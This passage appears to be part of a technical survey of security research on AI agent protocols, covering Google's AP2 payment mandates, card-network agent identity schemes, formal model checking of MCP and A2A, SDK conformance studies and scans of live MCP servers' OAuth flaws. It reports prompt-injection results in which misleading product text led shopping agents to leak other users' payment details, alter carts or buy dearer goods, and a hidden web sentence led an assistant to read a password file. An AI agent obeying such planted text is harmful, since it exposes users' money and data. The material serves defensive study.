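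In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger study on the sample software for version 0.2. They put misleading text into product descriptions and measured three outcomes on small Gemini models, the kind the sample agents use by default.

| What the text made the agent do | Success rate | Can a check on the records catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 90% of 50 trials | Yes, if the wallet ties each lookup to the logged-in user |
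| Put a wrong item, price or payee in the cart | 56% of 50 trials | Yes, by comparing the cart with what the shop displayed |
| Choose a dearer product because of a false claim | 73% of 90 trials | No |

The researchers refined their wording over several rounds, and the first two rates started at 32% and 14%. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than what an average shop would. In the second row, a user who was present could also have spotted the fault before approving the cart.

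AP2's limits stopped some of the damage. When the researchers applied them, a list of permitted payees rejected all 634 carts that sent the money to the wrong party, and a maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 carts with inflated prices. But the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these limits empty. The lookup of payment details happens before any mandate exists, so no mandate can restrict it. Google accepted a report of that leak as a moderate-severity bug, and the fault was still present when the study appeared in September 2026.

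The false claim is the hardest of the three to deal with. The checks that Louck and colleagues added to AP2 rejected none of the 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because each cart correctly listed a real product at its real price. They then tried asking the user to confirm whenever the agent chose something more expensive than the cheapest match. This flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted every legitimate request for a more expensive product that didn't state a budget. Under this rule, a stated budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount, so the 95-euro shoes would not be flagged.

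A better model helps, but a merchant or a wallet cannot tell which model an agent runs. The false claims worked on all 17 Google models tested, in 23% to 73% of trials, and on GPT-5.5 in 41%. They worked on Claude Opus 5 in 1.2% of trials, as it often held off until it could check the claim with the merchant. Google's consumer assistant ignored a misleading sentence that the researchers pasted into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all 12 trials when reading it on a web page.

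According to AP2's documentation, an agent may choose badly, and the protocol guarantees only that the limits cap the loss, which is a guarantee a protocol can give. For the shoe buyer, the worst outcome of one purchase is paying 120 euros for a pair worth much less.

### Mandates that allow too much

The strength of the guarantee depends on the limits, which the agent drafts. Aviv and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks for a camera for at most $50. The merchant's terms claim that the checkout may need some headroom. The agent drafts an open payment mandate with a maximum of $80 and no list of permitted payees, and a faulty internal check raises no warning. The user accepts the explanation and signs, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. A court or bank that later examined the records would find that the user had authorised $80.

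Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, warn the user if there is no list of payees, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. The last check works only if the trusted surface has been given the limit. A user who has told only the agent about a $50 limit would have to enter it again on the trusted surface, which is a small nuisance but probably worth it.

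Many wishes are also hard to express as limits. AP2 identifies acceptable goods by product number, so a user can authorise two particular models of shoe but not "comfortable running shoes". The documentation's example is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A mandate can cap the price, but version 0.2 defines no limit for distance from the stage. Companies may define new kinds of limit, but every company that checks the mandate then has to support them. Until they do, users must choose between a narrow mandate that leaves the agent little to do and a broad one that leaves it a lot of room for error.

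### What the card networks are adding

AP2 restricts what an agent may buy but does not establish whose agent it is. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, addresses that. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the public keys of agents that Visa has approved. The signature covers the site's address and expires quickly, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere. The shop can then admit approved agents while blocking unknown bots, much as Cloudflare's customers do with verified crawlers. However, a product description can still mislead an approved agent.

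Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, describes it as the layer that proves what AP2 records. It ties the user to a cryptographic key, states the limits on the agent, and shows each company only the information it needs. Louck and colleagues regard it as a tool for settling disputes after the purchase. Kaushik expects card issuers to use it when deciding whether to approve a payment, which would let them refuse one that breaches the agent's limits as well as prove the breach. Both uses seem possible, but the second requires issuers to be willing to decline payments on this basis.

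On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced contributions from Google (AP2) and Mastercard (Verifiable Intent). The alliance's payments working group will review both and develop them into specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group, so companies that can impose rules on banks and shops are helping to write the standard. That makes enforcement more likely, but also gives shops and users reason to watch how the group assigns costs.

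EMVCo, which writes the chip card specifications, is working on linking agent payment protocols to ordinary card payments. Its planned framework would let the companies in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised an agent to do, information they do not routinely share today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). In September 2026, the payments company Ant International was working with Visa and Mastercard to make agent protocols interoperable (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Some work of this kind, called "know your agent" after banks' know-your-customer checks, aims to establish who operates an agent and who is responsible for it. The FIDO Alliance's chief executive still called that question unresolved in September 2026 (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents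 requires open global standards*, 2026).

### Who bears the loss

AP2 leaves payment networks to decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake and how to handle disputes. Its documentation says the protocol will provide evidence that the networks can use to set liability rules. That evidence would favour different people in different cases.

The signed records show that the mistake was the credential provider's if it approved 130 euros against a limit of 120, or the merchant's if it shipped an order that doesn't match the hash. But if the agent buys the 95-euro shoes because of a false product description, the records show a purchase within the user's limits. The user will probably bear that loss unless the shop takes the shoes back, and the mandates do not preserve the description that misled the agent. The user would probably also bear the loss after saying 120 euros and then signing a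 mandate for 150 that the agent had drafted wrongly. Whether the agent's maker owes the user anything in these cases depends on their contract and on consumer law.

Mandates may therefore protect merchants and payment companies better than they protect users. A bank that treats every authenticated payment as authorised would have a stronger argument if the user had signed a mandate. Open mandates are also hard to reconcile with the European rule that ties an authentication code to one amount and payee, because the user signs the mandate before the final amount is set.

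Card networks could give shops a reason to require mandates by making them pay for disputed agent purchases they accepted without a mandate. The 2015 liability shift gave shops a similar reason to adopt chip terminals.

### How far any of this is in use

Agents already buy things, but few of their purchases seem to go through all of AP2's checks. In their August 2026 study, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies. Google says in its documentation that its agentic checkout feature buys directly on a shop's website, and that AP2 will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate whole purchases.

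PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one of these protocols to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. If several survive, refusal would be a weaker means of enforcement, because a shop that insists on AP2 mandates may lose the sale to one that accepts another protocol with looser checks. Card networks are better placed to insist, because many of these purchases will end in a card payment whichever protocol the agent used.

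## Formal models and software tests of agent protocols

A bug report revealed that AP2 allowed a $160 payment for a $120 cart. Researchers now look for such gaps systematically, using software that tries the sequences of steps a specification allows. In December 2025, the survey *Systematization of Knowledge* still described formal verification of MCP as a largely open problem. By September 2026, Jiang, Yu and colleagues had modelled AP2 and three other payment protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). Their 86 checks reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and produced 40 new findings.

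*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is the study most relevant to safety rules in general. It presents a tool called AgentThread and applies it to five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Client Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP, which gives agents verifiable identities), and the now-archived Agent Communication Protocol.

### From a sentence to a failing run

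The researchers collect each protocol's specification, data formats and SDK documentation by hand. With some human help, software then extracts every clause that affects behaviour. For each clause it records the source passage, the party that has to obey, and a label of MUST, SHOULD, MAY or "not specified". MCP yielded 37 clauses and A2A 17. If a clause has two possible readings, the software flags it, and the later analysis tries both.

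AgentThread next turns these records into a mathematical model of the protocol and searches for a run that breaks a chosen safety rule. When it finds one, it translates the run into calls to a real SDK, using connecting code that the researchers wrote for each protocol. If the SDK follows the same steps to the same bad state, the test confirms the finding. When the failure is a missing mechanism, such as a function for cancelling a credential, the researchers inspect the source code instead.

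The labels determine how to interpret a failure, since only breaking a MUST violates the protocol. Zheng and colleagues call a failure a design gap if the specification does not mention the subject. They need this category because they chose the safety rules themselves, and a protocol's designers may never have intended to meet some of them.

### A rule that powers may not grow

The models are in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a series of states. A TLA+ description gives the starting state, the steps that can lead from one state to the next, and an invariant, which is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. A program called a model checker begins at the starting state and tries every possible step, then every step after that. If it reaches a state where the invariant is false, it prints the steps that led there.

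Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, the earlier version of the study from March 2026, give an invariant for delegation. For any two different agents a and b,

delegated(a, b) ⊆ original(a).

In words, the powers that a hands to b must all be among the powers that a had at the start.

Suppose a user's assistant can read the calendar and make payments, and a booking agent can only search for hotels. The assistant lets the booking agent read the calendar, which is allowed because the assistant had that power originally. The booking agent then passes the power to a price-comparison agent, but it did not have that power originally, so the invariant is now false and the model checker reports a two-step run.

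A2A's specification has no rule against the second step, so the researchers class this as a design gap. The formula, called "delegation monotonicity", is stricter than its name suggests. It counts only an agent's original powers, so it rules out this arrangement even though the comparison agent has gained nothing that the assistant did not already have, and the user might be happy with it. A formula that also counted powers received from others would allow the arrangement and still stop the booking agent from handing out the power to make payments.

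Some invariants fail almost automatically. One requires at least as many log entries as messages. If a specification never requires logging, the first unlogged message breaks this invariant, and a careful reader would have found the gap without a model checker. Model checking is more useful when a failure takes several steps, and for every failure it finds, it produces a run that somebody can try on real software.

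AgentThread's models are small. The A2A model has four agents, three powers and eight messages, and no run in any model has more than 12 operations. A failure in a small model is also a failure in a larger system that contains the same parts, but a pass is weaker evidence because a fault that requires five agents would not show up in a model with four.

The formal models also contain no language model. Whether outside text influenced an action is a hyperproperty, meaning that checking it requires comparing multiple runs, so the formal models instead count the agent as compromised once a harmful tool result enters the state that controls it. Model checking can therefore show that nothing in the protocol stops harmful text from reaching that state, but not how often a real language model would follow the text.

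### Thirty-five findings and some bookkeeping

Applying 11 safety rules to five protocols gives 55 combinations. The table counts the results in the paper's main matrix.

| Protocol | Gap confirmed in software | Gap in the specification or model only | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
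| Agent Communication Protocol | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 10 | 10 |

That makes 35 specification-level findings, 12 of them confirmed by tests. Zheng and Zhang's March version had 33. MCP had no passes, but the rules cover many things its designers left to applications, so this does not make it the least safe of the five protocols. Zheng and colleagues consider the Agent Client Protocol's handling of files the most severe problem in any single protocol. The protocol does not restrict where an agent can write files, and it makes asking the user first optional (a MAY).

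The researchers ran 80 implementation tests, up from 42 in March. The tests also revealed errors in the models. In one model, MCP accepted requests it should refuse, but in the real SDK the HTTP connection code made up for the missing check.

The paper's tables do not quite agree. The list of model-checker runs shows 24 violations on single protocols, so the other 11 findings must come from another source, perhaps from reading the specifications. The matrix lists seven gaps in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol as unconfirmed, but the table of test results marks them as confirmed, which would raise the confirmed total from 12 to 19. The text names two gaps common to all five protocols, but the matrix shows four: logging, the handling of credentials, user consent and safe behaviour after errors. These differences do not change the general picture, but the exact counts are less certain than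 the abstract suggests.

### Who has to sanitise a tool's output

Most of the failures concern behaviour that the protocols only recommend or don't address. The clearest breach of a MUST concerns MCP's requirement that servers sanitise tool outputs. The researchers put five texts containing injected instructions through version 1.26.0 of the SDK, and all five came out unchanged. They also tested three official example servers, which fetch web pages, query a database and manage code. All 11 injection patterns they tried got through.

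Zheng and colleagues call the SDK's behaviour a direct violation, but the rule applies to servers, and the SDK only passes on whatever a server's developer gives it. It can't distinguish "delete the old files" as an attack from the same words in a manual that the user asked for. The example servers are better evidence because they are complete servers, so the MUST plainly applies to them. Developers also copy example servers, so an omission there is likely to spread.

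Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, independently examined the same version of the Python SDK. They counted a breach of a written rule only after checking that the SDK, rather than another program, was responsible. Their published categories of confirmed breaches do not include sanitising. This is only weak evidence that they would assign that duty to the server's author, because they are withholding the details until the maintainers have fixed the problems.

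MCP does not define what counts as clean output, whoever is responsible for producing it, and natural language makes this hard to define. Web developers have sanitised text for decades by replacing the characters that a browser would treat as code. A tester can check this completely because the browser's language has a fixed grammar and the list of dangerous characters is short. A language model's input has no such grammar, and almost any sentence can act as an instruction in the right context. A test in which five texts pass through unchanged therefore shows that a server does no filtering, but blocking all five would show only that the server recognises those five.

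Suppose a server fetches 10,000 pages a day, of which 10 contain a harmful instruction. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful pages and wrongly alters 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it stops nine attacks, lets one through and damages about 100 harmless pages. MCP's text provides no way to decide whether this server conforms. The specification could name a test collection and a minimum score, which would make the rule testable, although attackers could then practise on the same collection. It could also require servers to label text from outside sources as untrusted. A tester could easily check for the label, but it would protect users only if the host acted on it.

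Some companies leave enforcement to a separate program. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway between the agent and its servers that scans every response for injected instructions, leaked passwords and personal data. The gateway can be set to block a suspicious response, sanitise it or only log it. A company can then enforce its own policy in one place, but the gateway does not make the servers behind it conform, and if it is set only to log, the harmful text still reaches the model.

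### Does a MUST make an SDK more complete?

One disputed rule is weak evidence about MUSTs in general. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) checked ten official MCP SDKs, each for a different programming language, against 275 clauses of a 2025 version of the MCP specification. Software found the code relevant to each clause, and a language model judged whether the code implemented it.

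Yang and colleagues conclude that developers mostly follow the mandatory core and skip the optional rules. Their own figures don't support this. They found far more missing optional rules, but the specification also contains far more of them. Only 59 of the 275 clauses are MUSTs that apply in all circumstances. The other 216 are conditional MUSTs, SHOULDs, MAYs and the like. Dividing the missing clauses by the number in each group gives these rates:

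| SDK | Unconditional MUSTs missing | Other clauses missing |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 29% | 35% |
| TypeScript | 34% | 29% |
| Go | 31% | 29% |
| Swift | 59% | 63% |
| PHP | 71% | 78% |
| All ten | 47% | 46% |

The SDK's programming language made a large difference, while the strength of the wording made almost none. This is probably the most direct evidence on whether a MUST changes agent software, and it suggests that wording alone does little. But the comparison of MUST with SHOULD is not clean, because the second group includes 78 conditional MUSTs. Some clauses also bind hosts or server authors, so no SDK could implement them. When experts checked a sample, 14% of the supposed omissions were false alarms, and the figure for Python was 35%.

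The study's claim about danger is much less convincing. Its software classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, so the classification hardly separates risks from harmless gaps. In the paper's leading example, a server SHOULD notify clients when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sends this notice automatically and the Python SDK does not, so a malicious server could add new instructions to a tool's description without notifying clients, but its owner can remove the notice whichever SDK they use. A client would be better protected if it compared the new description with the old one. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the notice is still a SHOULD, and it goes only to clients that have subscribed to it.

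Other omissions were serious. For example, the Python SDK checked that a client's token had not expired before sending it, but not that the token came from the right authorisation server. The maintainers gave the report of this flaw their highest priority. They acknowledged most of the 26 reports that Yang and colleagues submitted, and invited the researchers to contribute to MCP's test suite.

Sun and colleagues compared the MCP SDKs with the machine-readable part of the specification, which includes a rule that a certain number must lie between 0 and 1. The Python SDK accepted a value of 1,001. They also had a language model look for breaches of the rules written in prose. It flagged 39, but only 5 remained after a review of the surrounding code and, where possible, a test. In one false alarm, the function the model had read lacked a check that another part of the SDK performed. In total,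 they confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, none of which MCP's official test suite had found.

Most of these gaps were minor, and nearly half concerned the format of web addresses. All 32 public servers that Sun and colleagues probed accepted malformed addresses in fields that only describe the server. But of the 21 that also let users look up a resource by its identifier, 15 rejected malformed identifiers. Developers seem to add their own checks where bad input would matter, so although an SDK's omissions reach many servers, they do less harm than their number suggests.

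### When two protocols meet

An SDK can at least implement the rules of its own protocol. Zheng and colleagues also built eight models of two protocols, or two uses of the same protocol, connected by a bridge, which is software that carries information between them. They checked 43 obligations and found counterexamples to 30.

In March, Zheng and Zhang had reported violations of 20 out of 21 such rules. The lower rate in June probably doesn't reflect an improvement. Twelve of the 43 obligations were controls that a correctly working bridge should satisfy, such as not reporting a login that never happened. If all 12 passed, then 30 of the other 31 failed, about the same proportion as before. Failures this widespread show that hardly anything in these protocols addresses their combination, though they don't show which combinations are most dangerous.

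The assistant that read a password file because of a hidden sentence on a web page is an example of this. Security researchers at Snyk Labs described a similar chain of events, which Zheng and colleagues use as their main example. A rule that text from the network must not authorise reading a local file and sending it out would have prevented the harm, but neither the server that fetches the page nor the one that opens the file can apply that rule.

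Translating a request between protocols can also lose the record of a user's consent, or the requirement to get it. Suppose one protocol requires the user's approval before an agent shares a document, and another has no field for approval. A bridge that converts requests from the first to the second cannot include either, so the receiving agent gets a well-formed request and proceeds. Both specifications may be sound on their own, and the fault is in the bridge, which neither describes.

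A standards group can set requirements only for the roles in its own protocol. The MCP specification can bind hosts, clients and servers, and the A2A specification can bind agents that send or receive tasks. A bridge between the two acts as a client towards one side and a server towards the other, and it can meet both sets of requirements and still connect the protocols unsafely. This also makes the problem hard to report, because a security team usually wants to see a fault in its own product that it can fix, and each maintainer can correctly reply that its part works as designed.

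Zheng and colleagues say that no protocol is responsible for these combinations. That is slightly too strong for two MCP servers connected to one host, because the MCP specification makes the host responsible for security policies in general. But MCP has no rule about what the host must do with one server's output before calling another. When MCP is joined to A2A, the host's general duty covers only the MCP half of the path.

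Most of the evidence here comes from formal models. The researchers tested two kinds of combination on real software: chains of MCP servers, and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. Part of the second test consisted of reading code. They had no software to test for protocol pairs without a bridge in production use.

### Duties without a mechanism

For four of the protocols, the researchers also recorded who was supposed to apply each safety control and whether the SDK enforced it. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, the specification assigned the control to someone but the SDK had no mechanism for applying it. ANP's check of an agent's identity was the only security control both assigned and enforced. The other controls that the SDKs enforced concerned the format of messages or the order of steps.

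Not all of the 18 gaps are faults in the SDKs. A library cannot display a confirmation box, because the host controls the screen. But it could require the host's developer to supply a confirmation function, and block tool calls without one. A developer could still deliberately supply a function that always answers yes, but could no longer leave confirmation out just by forgetting to add it, as can happen at present.

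ANP's success also needs a caveat, because Zheng and Zhang may well have examined different documents for the two versions of their paper. In March, they called it the Agent Negotiation Protocol and described it as a white paper, the least mature of the five protocols. By June, they were calling it the Agent Network Protocol and described its built-in security as the strongest.

### What remains if everybody complies

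A2A's optional safeguards do not close all of its gaps. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) models version 1.0.0 of A2A with 37 states and 76 transitions, and assumes that every party obeys every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional (MAY) safeguard. It still finds 11 weaknesses.

A2A does not record who owns the identifier that links the tasks in a conversation, so any authenticated client that learns the identifier can add a task to someone else's conversation and receive answers based on its contents. An easy fix would be for the specification to tie each identifier to its creator, so that the receiving agent could refuse any client the creator had not authorised.

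Another weakness is that agents describe their own skills, and nobody verifies the descriptions. A2A nevertheless passes "capability attestation" in AgentThread's matrix. Both results can be right, because Zheng and Zhang defined that check to cover only whether a description is cryptographically tied to the agent that issued it. A signature can prove that an agent claimed to be good at tax law without proving that the claim is true.

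Lotfi and colleagues also list the weakness in the earlier hotel booking, where the payment agent could authenticate only the booking agent that passed it the task. *AIP* (2026) describes the same limit in MCP's access tokens, which do not record the chain of delegation. The holder of a token also cannot narrow the powers it grants before passing it on. *AIP* proposes credentials that authenticate the whole chain. With these, the payment agent could check whether the powers it received exceeded those the user first granted, and refuse the task if they did. A counterparty could then enforce the delegation rule, which a model checker can only test.

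Language models did much of the work in this study, and the researchers corrected some of it. After an automated review had accepted 16 candidate weaknesses, the researchers rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and removed one duplicate. A language model given only the specification, without the formal model, proposed nine attacks, all of which A2A's rules or the review ruled out. The researchers made the final judgments, so the 11 remaining candidates depend on their reading of the text.

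### The July 2026 revision

These MCP results all come from earlier versions of the protocol, so none describes the current one exactly. Yang and colleagues used a version from mid-2025, and both AgentThread and Sun and colleagues used the one from November 2025. AgentThread found that a user's credentials stayed valid after an MCP session had closed. The July 2026 revision abolished sessions, so that test no longer applies in its original form, although a token can still outlast the task the user granted it for. The revision did not change the MUST on sanitising.

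The revision also created new rules to test. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes the requirements for the string that a server sends with a question and gets back with the answer. If the string affects permissions or business decisions, the server must protect it against tampering. If an operation may happen only once, the server must also prevent anyone from using the string twice. An expiry time and a link to the user are only recommended.

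A tester can check the first two requirements by altering the string or sending it again. But both requirements depend on the string's purpose, which the tester may not be able to work out because the protocol lets the server's developer make the string unreadable to everyone else.

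## Scans of live agent servers: how far the rules are followed

The servers developers put on the internet can be better or worse than the SDKs and example servers they start from. Two studies published in 2026 scanned live MCP servers, which makes it possible to check whether operators follow individual rules.

### From 28,715 addresses to 119 servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the larger scan for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, for traces typical of MCP, such as its message names, and found 28,715 addresses. A script sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found that one was not an MCP server.

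| How the server controls access | Servers | Share | MCP's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% | Allowed, because authorisation is OPTIONAL |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | Arguably departs from a SHOULD |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | Follows the SHOULD |

In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that supports authorisation over HTTP SHOULD follow the protocol's rules for OAuth sign-ins. A fixed key, which works like a password for programs, may still be sensible for a server with a single user.

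Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that apparently held nothing sensitive, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. That server conformed to MCP's authorisation rules just as well as a public weather service would.

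Testing OAuth properly requires signing in, which sharply reduced the sample. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register automatically. From these, the researchers removed 387 duplicates, 316 servers that companies had closed to outsiders, and others that did not work or did not suit the test, leaving 119.

The researchers connected to the 119 servers with the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor and recorded the traffic. Their software flagged suspicious exchanges and sent altered requests, producing 379 alerts. The researchers checked all of them by hand and rejected 54. Every server had at least one flaw. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts by type add up to 335.

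### A sign-in with PKCE

One of the rules tested concerns PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the code that a login server sends back through the user's browser. The client first generates a long random secret, computes its hash, and opens the sign-in page with the hash in the address. When the user agrees, the login server stores the hash with a one-time code and sends the code to the client's return address. To exchange the code for an access token, the client must send the secret, which the login server hashes and compares with the stored hash. A thief who intercepts only the code cannot get a token without the secret.

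In a weaker variant called "plain", the client sends the secret itself in the first step, so anyone who can read that request can also use the code.

MCP states that clients MUST use PKCE, but the matching requirement for login servers is in another document. MCP requires login servers to implement OAuth 2.1, and the draft it cites, the IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2025), states that they MUST reject a request without a PKCE hash if it comes from a client that cannot keep a long-term password, such as an app on the user's computer. Zhou and colleagues recommend raising PKCE enforcement from a SHOULD to a MUST, but MCP already makes it a MUST by requiring OAuth 2.1. If security researchers who study MCP can miss this, developers of small servers probably will too.

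The requirement is also weak because OAuth 2.1 is unfinished. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) published another draft of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* in October. Another weakness is that the login server may belong to a different company from the MCP server. The MCP specification contains several MUSTs for the login server, but that server's implementation details are "beyond the scope of this specification".

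### The flaws and the rules they break

The table sorts the nine types of flaw by how common they were. The last column compares each type with MCP's November 2025 text and the OAuth draft that text cites.

| Flaw | Share of the 119 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 95.8% | No clear rule |
| Lets a client leave out PKCE or use "plain" | 68.1% | MUST for leaving it out, but "plain" is allowed |
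| Does not show the user where the code will go | 60.5% | Depends on how the client registered |
| Sends the code to an address that does not exactly match the registered one | 23.5% | MUST |
| Accepts a client that never registered | 10.1% | MUST |
| Uses PKCE with the client but not with a further service behind the server | 10.1% | No clear rule |
| Trusts a return address that an attacker can alter | 5.9% | MUST, if read broadly |
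| Accepts the same code twice | 5.0% | MUST |
| Missing or predictable "state" value | 2.5% | SHOULD |

The most common flaw is also the hardest to call a violation. An attacker registers a client with their own website as the return address, then sends a victim a link to the real sign-in page. If the victim approves, the login server sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the victim's account. Enforcing PKCE would not prevent this, because the attacker writes the link and can include the hash of a secret they know.

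Under MCP, login servers MUST take precautions against sending users to "untrusted" addresses. The standard doesn't specify whether an address counts as trusted if a stranger has just registered it, which automatic registration is designed to allow. Nine of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues reported received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Seven of those nine involved sending users to such addresses, so they broke no clear MUST.

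Zhou and colleagues want MCP to use a MUST to restrict return addresses. Many clients run on the user's computer and only need a return address on that machine, so a login server could reject return addresses on ordinary websites without affecting those clients. That would also block agents that run in the cloud, unless the operator had approved their addresses.

The 68.1% figure for PKCE mixes violations with permitted behaviour, since a login server may support "plain" for clients that can't use a stronger method. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that 67.5% of servers accepted requests with no PKCE at all. If that is a separate count, nearly all the cases in the 68.1% violated a MUST requirement, but it may be a slightly different version of the same figure.

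The missing display is harder to classify. MCP's rule that a login server MUST show the name of the site that will receive the code appears only in the part about a newer registration method. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) has a similar MUST for consent pages shown before a third party's login. Because 81 of the 119 servers pass the user on to another service, this second rule probably covers some of the failures, but the paper doesn't give a number.

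By contrast, the rule on exact matching is hard to dispute. Of the 28 servers that broke it, 15 would send the code to a different website. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a nonexistent page on the registered site.

The flaw that affected seven servers is that they put the return address in a value that passes through the user's browser, and do not check whether that value was altered before it came back. One of these servers gives agents access to databases. A safer design keeps the address on the server and sends the browser only a random reference to it.

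Zhou and colleagues did not test whether servers reject tokens meant for another server, a check that has been a MUST since June 2025. WorkOS says many implementers omit this check, but without such a test the rate remains unmeasured.

### MUST against SHOULD

These results do not show that developers follow MUSTs more often than SHOULDs. Failure rates for the clear MUSTs range from 5% for reused codes, through 23.5% for exact addresses, to 68% for PKCE. The one clear SHOULD in the table has the lowest failure rate, 2.5%. It covers "state", a random value that the client sends and expects back, so that it can reject the result of a sign-in it did not start. But the client generates this value, and every test used the same client, Copilot, so the 2.5% largely reflects how Copilot behaves. The SHOULD on using OAuth was followed much less often, since 49% of the servers that had any access control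 used fixed keys instead.

Compliance varies from one MUST rule to another, and that variation is more informative than any gap between MUST and SHOULD. A server that fails to enforce PKCE still works with every honest client, because honest clients always send the hash. A client MUST check that the login server advertises PKCE and refuse to continue if it does not, but an ordinary sign-in does not show whether the server would also have accepted a request without PKCE, so the client can act only on the advertisement. Browsers likewise can't tell from an ordinary connection whether a server still accepts TLS 1.0.

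Visibility is only part of the explanation. Honest clients never use an authorization code twice, so normal use wouldn't reveal a server that allowed it, yet 95% of servers refused the second attempt. Existing OAuth software probably deletes used codes by default, whereas PKCE began as an optional extension. Weak enforcement of PKCE also predates MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, in which an attacker could bypass PKCE at 43% of those that supported it.

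### What the sample leaves out

The 119 servers are 1.5% of those found and about 5% of those using OAuth. All of them offer automatic registration, so they are not a random sample. The 95.8% rate for the most common flaw therefore does not apply to OAuth servers in general, since only 46% of them advertised automatic registration and a server without it cannot have the flaw. The researchers also had to leave out servers that companies had closed to outsiders, whose operators may well be more careful.

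The larger figures have problems too. The researchers counted each combination of address and port as a separate server, and more than a third of the 1,118 they later examined were duplicates. If the open servers include many copies of the same few services, 40.55% is a poor estimate of the share of operators who don't require a login. FOFA and Shodan can also miss servers behind a large delivery network or a firewall, and neither search engine can find servers that run on users' own computers.

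### A login that comes with the hosting

The results differ for servers listed in public directories. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that lists and hosts MCP servers. The Smithery sample contained 50 of the most used servers, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 that few people use.

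| | Hosted on Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that could be reached | 56 | 20 |
| Required a login | 53 | 10 |
| Let anyone list their tools | 0 | 7 (35%) |
| Failed after connecting | 3 | 3 |

Sohail writes that MCP mandates OAuth for hosted servers, but the specification makes authorisation OPTIONAL for both groups, so its wording cannot explain the difference between them. Smithery runs a gateway in front of every server it hosts, and a client must get a token there before it can open an MCP session. Developers on the platform therefore get a login without writing one, even if they have not read the specification.

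Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the seven open servers were distributed at random among the 76, the probability that none would be on Smithery would be about 1 in 28,000. But that calculation treats the servers as independent, and Smithery's 56 servers share one gateway, so their results are closer to the result of one decision covering all of them.

Sohail raises a better objection, which is self-selection. Developers who choose Smithery may be the kind who would have added a login anyway. But then a few open servers should still have turned up, especially among the 50 that hardly anyone uses. None did, which is the result a gateway would produce. The two groups may also differ in purpose. Sohail reports how many tools the open servers offered but not what they were for, and a server that looks up public documentation doesn't need a login. If the open servers were of that kind, the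 35% would not be a sign of carelessness, although Smithery's gateway would still require a login from everyone.

More than 60% of the Smithery addresses could not be reached, compared with 31% of the others, and nobody knows how the unreachable servers would have behaved. The date of the measurements is also uncertain, because Sohail gives it as June 2025 but the citation for the scanning tool is from 2026. A platform default is the most plausible explanation for now, but a study that followed developers as they moved to or from a platform would be much stronger evidence.

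Sohail describes the Smithery servers as enforcing OAuth with PKCE, but the comparison shows only that a login exists. A refused connection doesn't reveal how well the login works, and Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in the login of each of the 119 servers they tested. A shared gateway at least lets one team fix such a flaw for every server, though the flaw affects all of them until it is fixed.

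Sohail is also concerned about dependence on a few companies. Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 servers. The usual index of concentration, the sum of the squares of each company's share, is 0.736 here, far above the 0.25 that American competition authorities have treated as highly concentrated. Most of this concentration comes from the sampling, since 56 of the 76 servers were on Smithery. If all of those used Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, the index for the other 20 is about 0.28. Cloudflare's large share may also help explain why the two studies found such different rates of open servers, because the search engines that Zhou and colleagues used can miss servers behind such networks.

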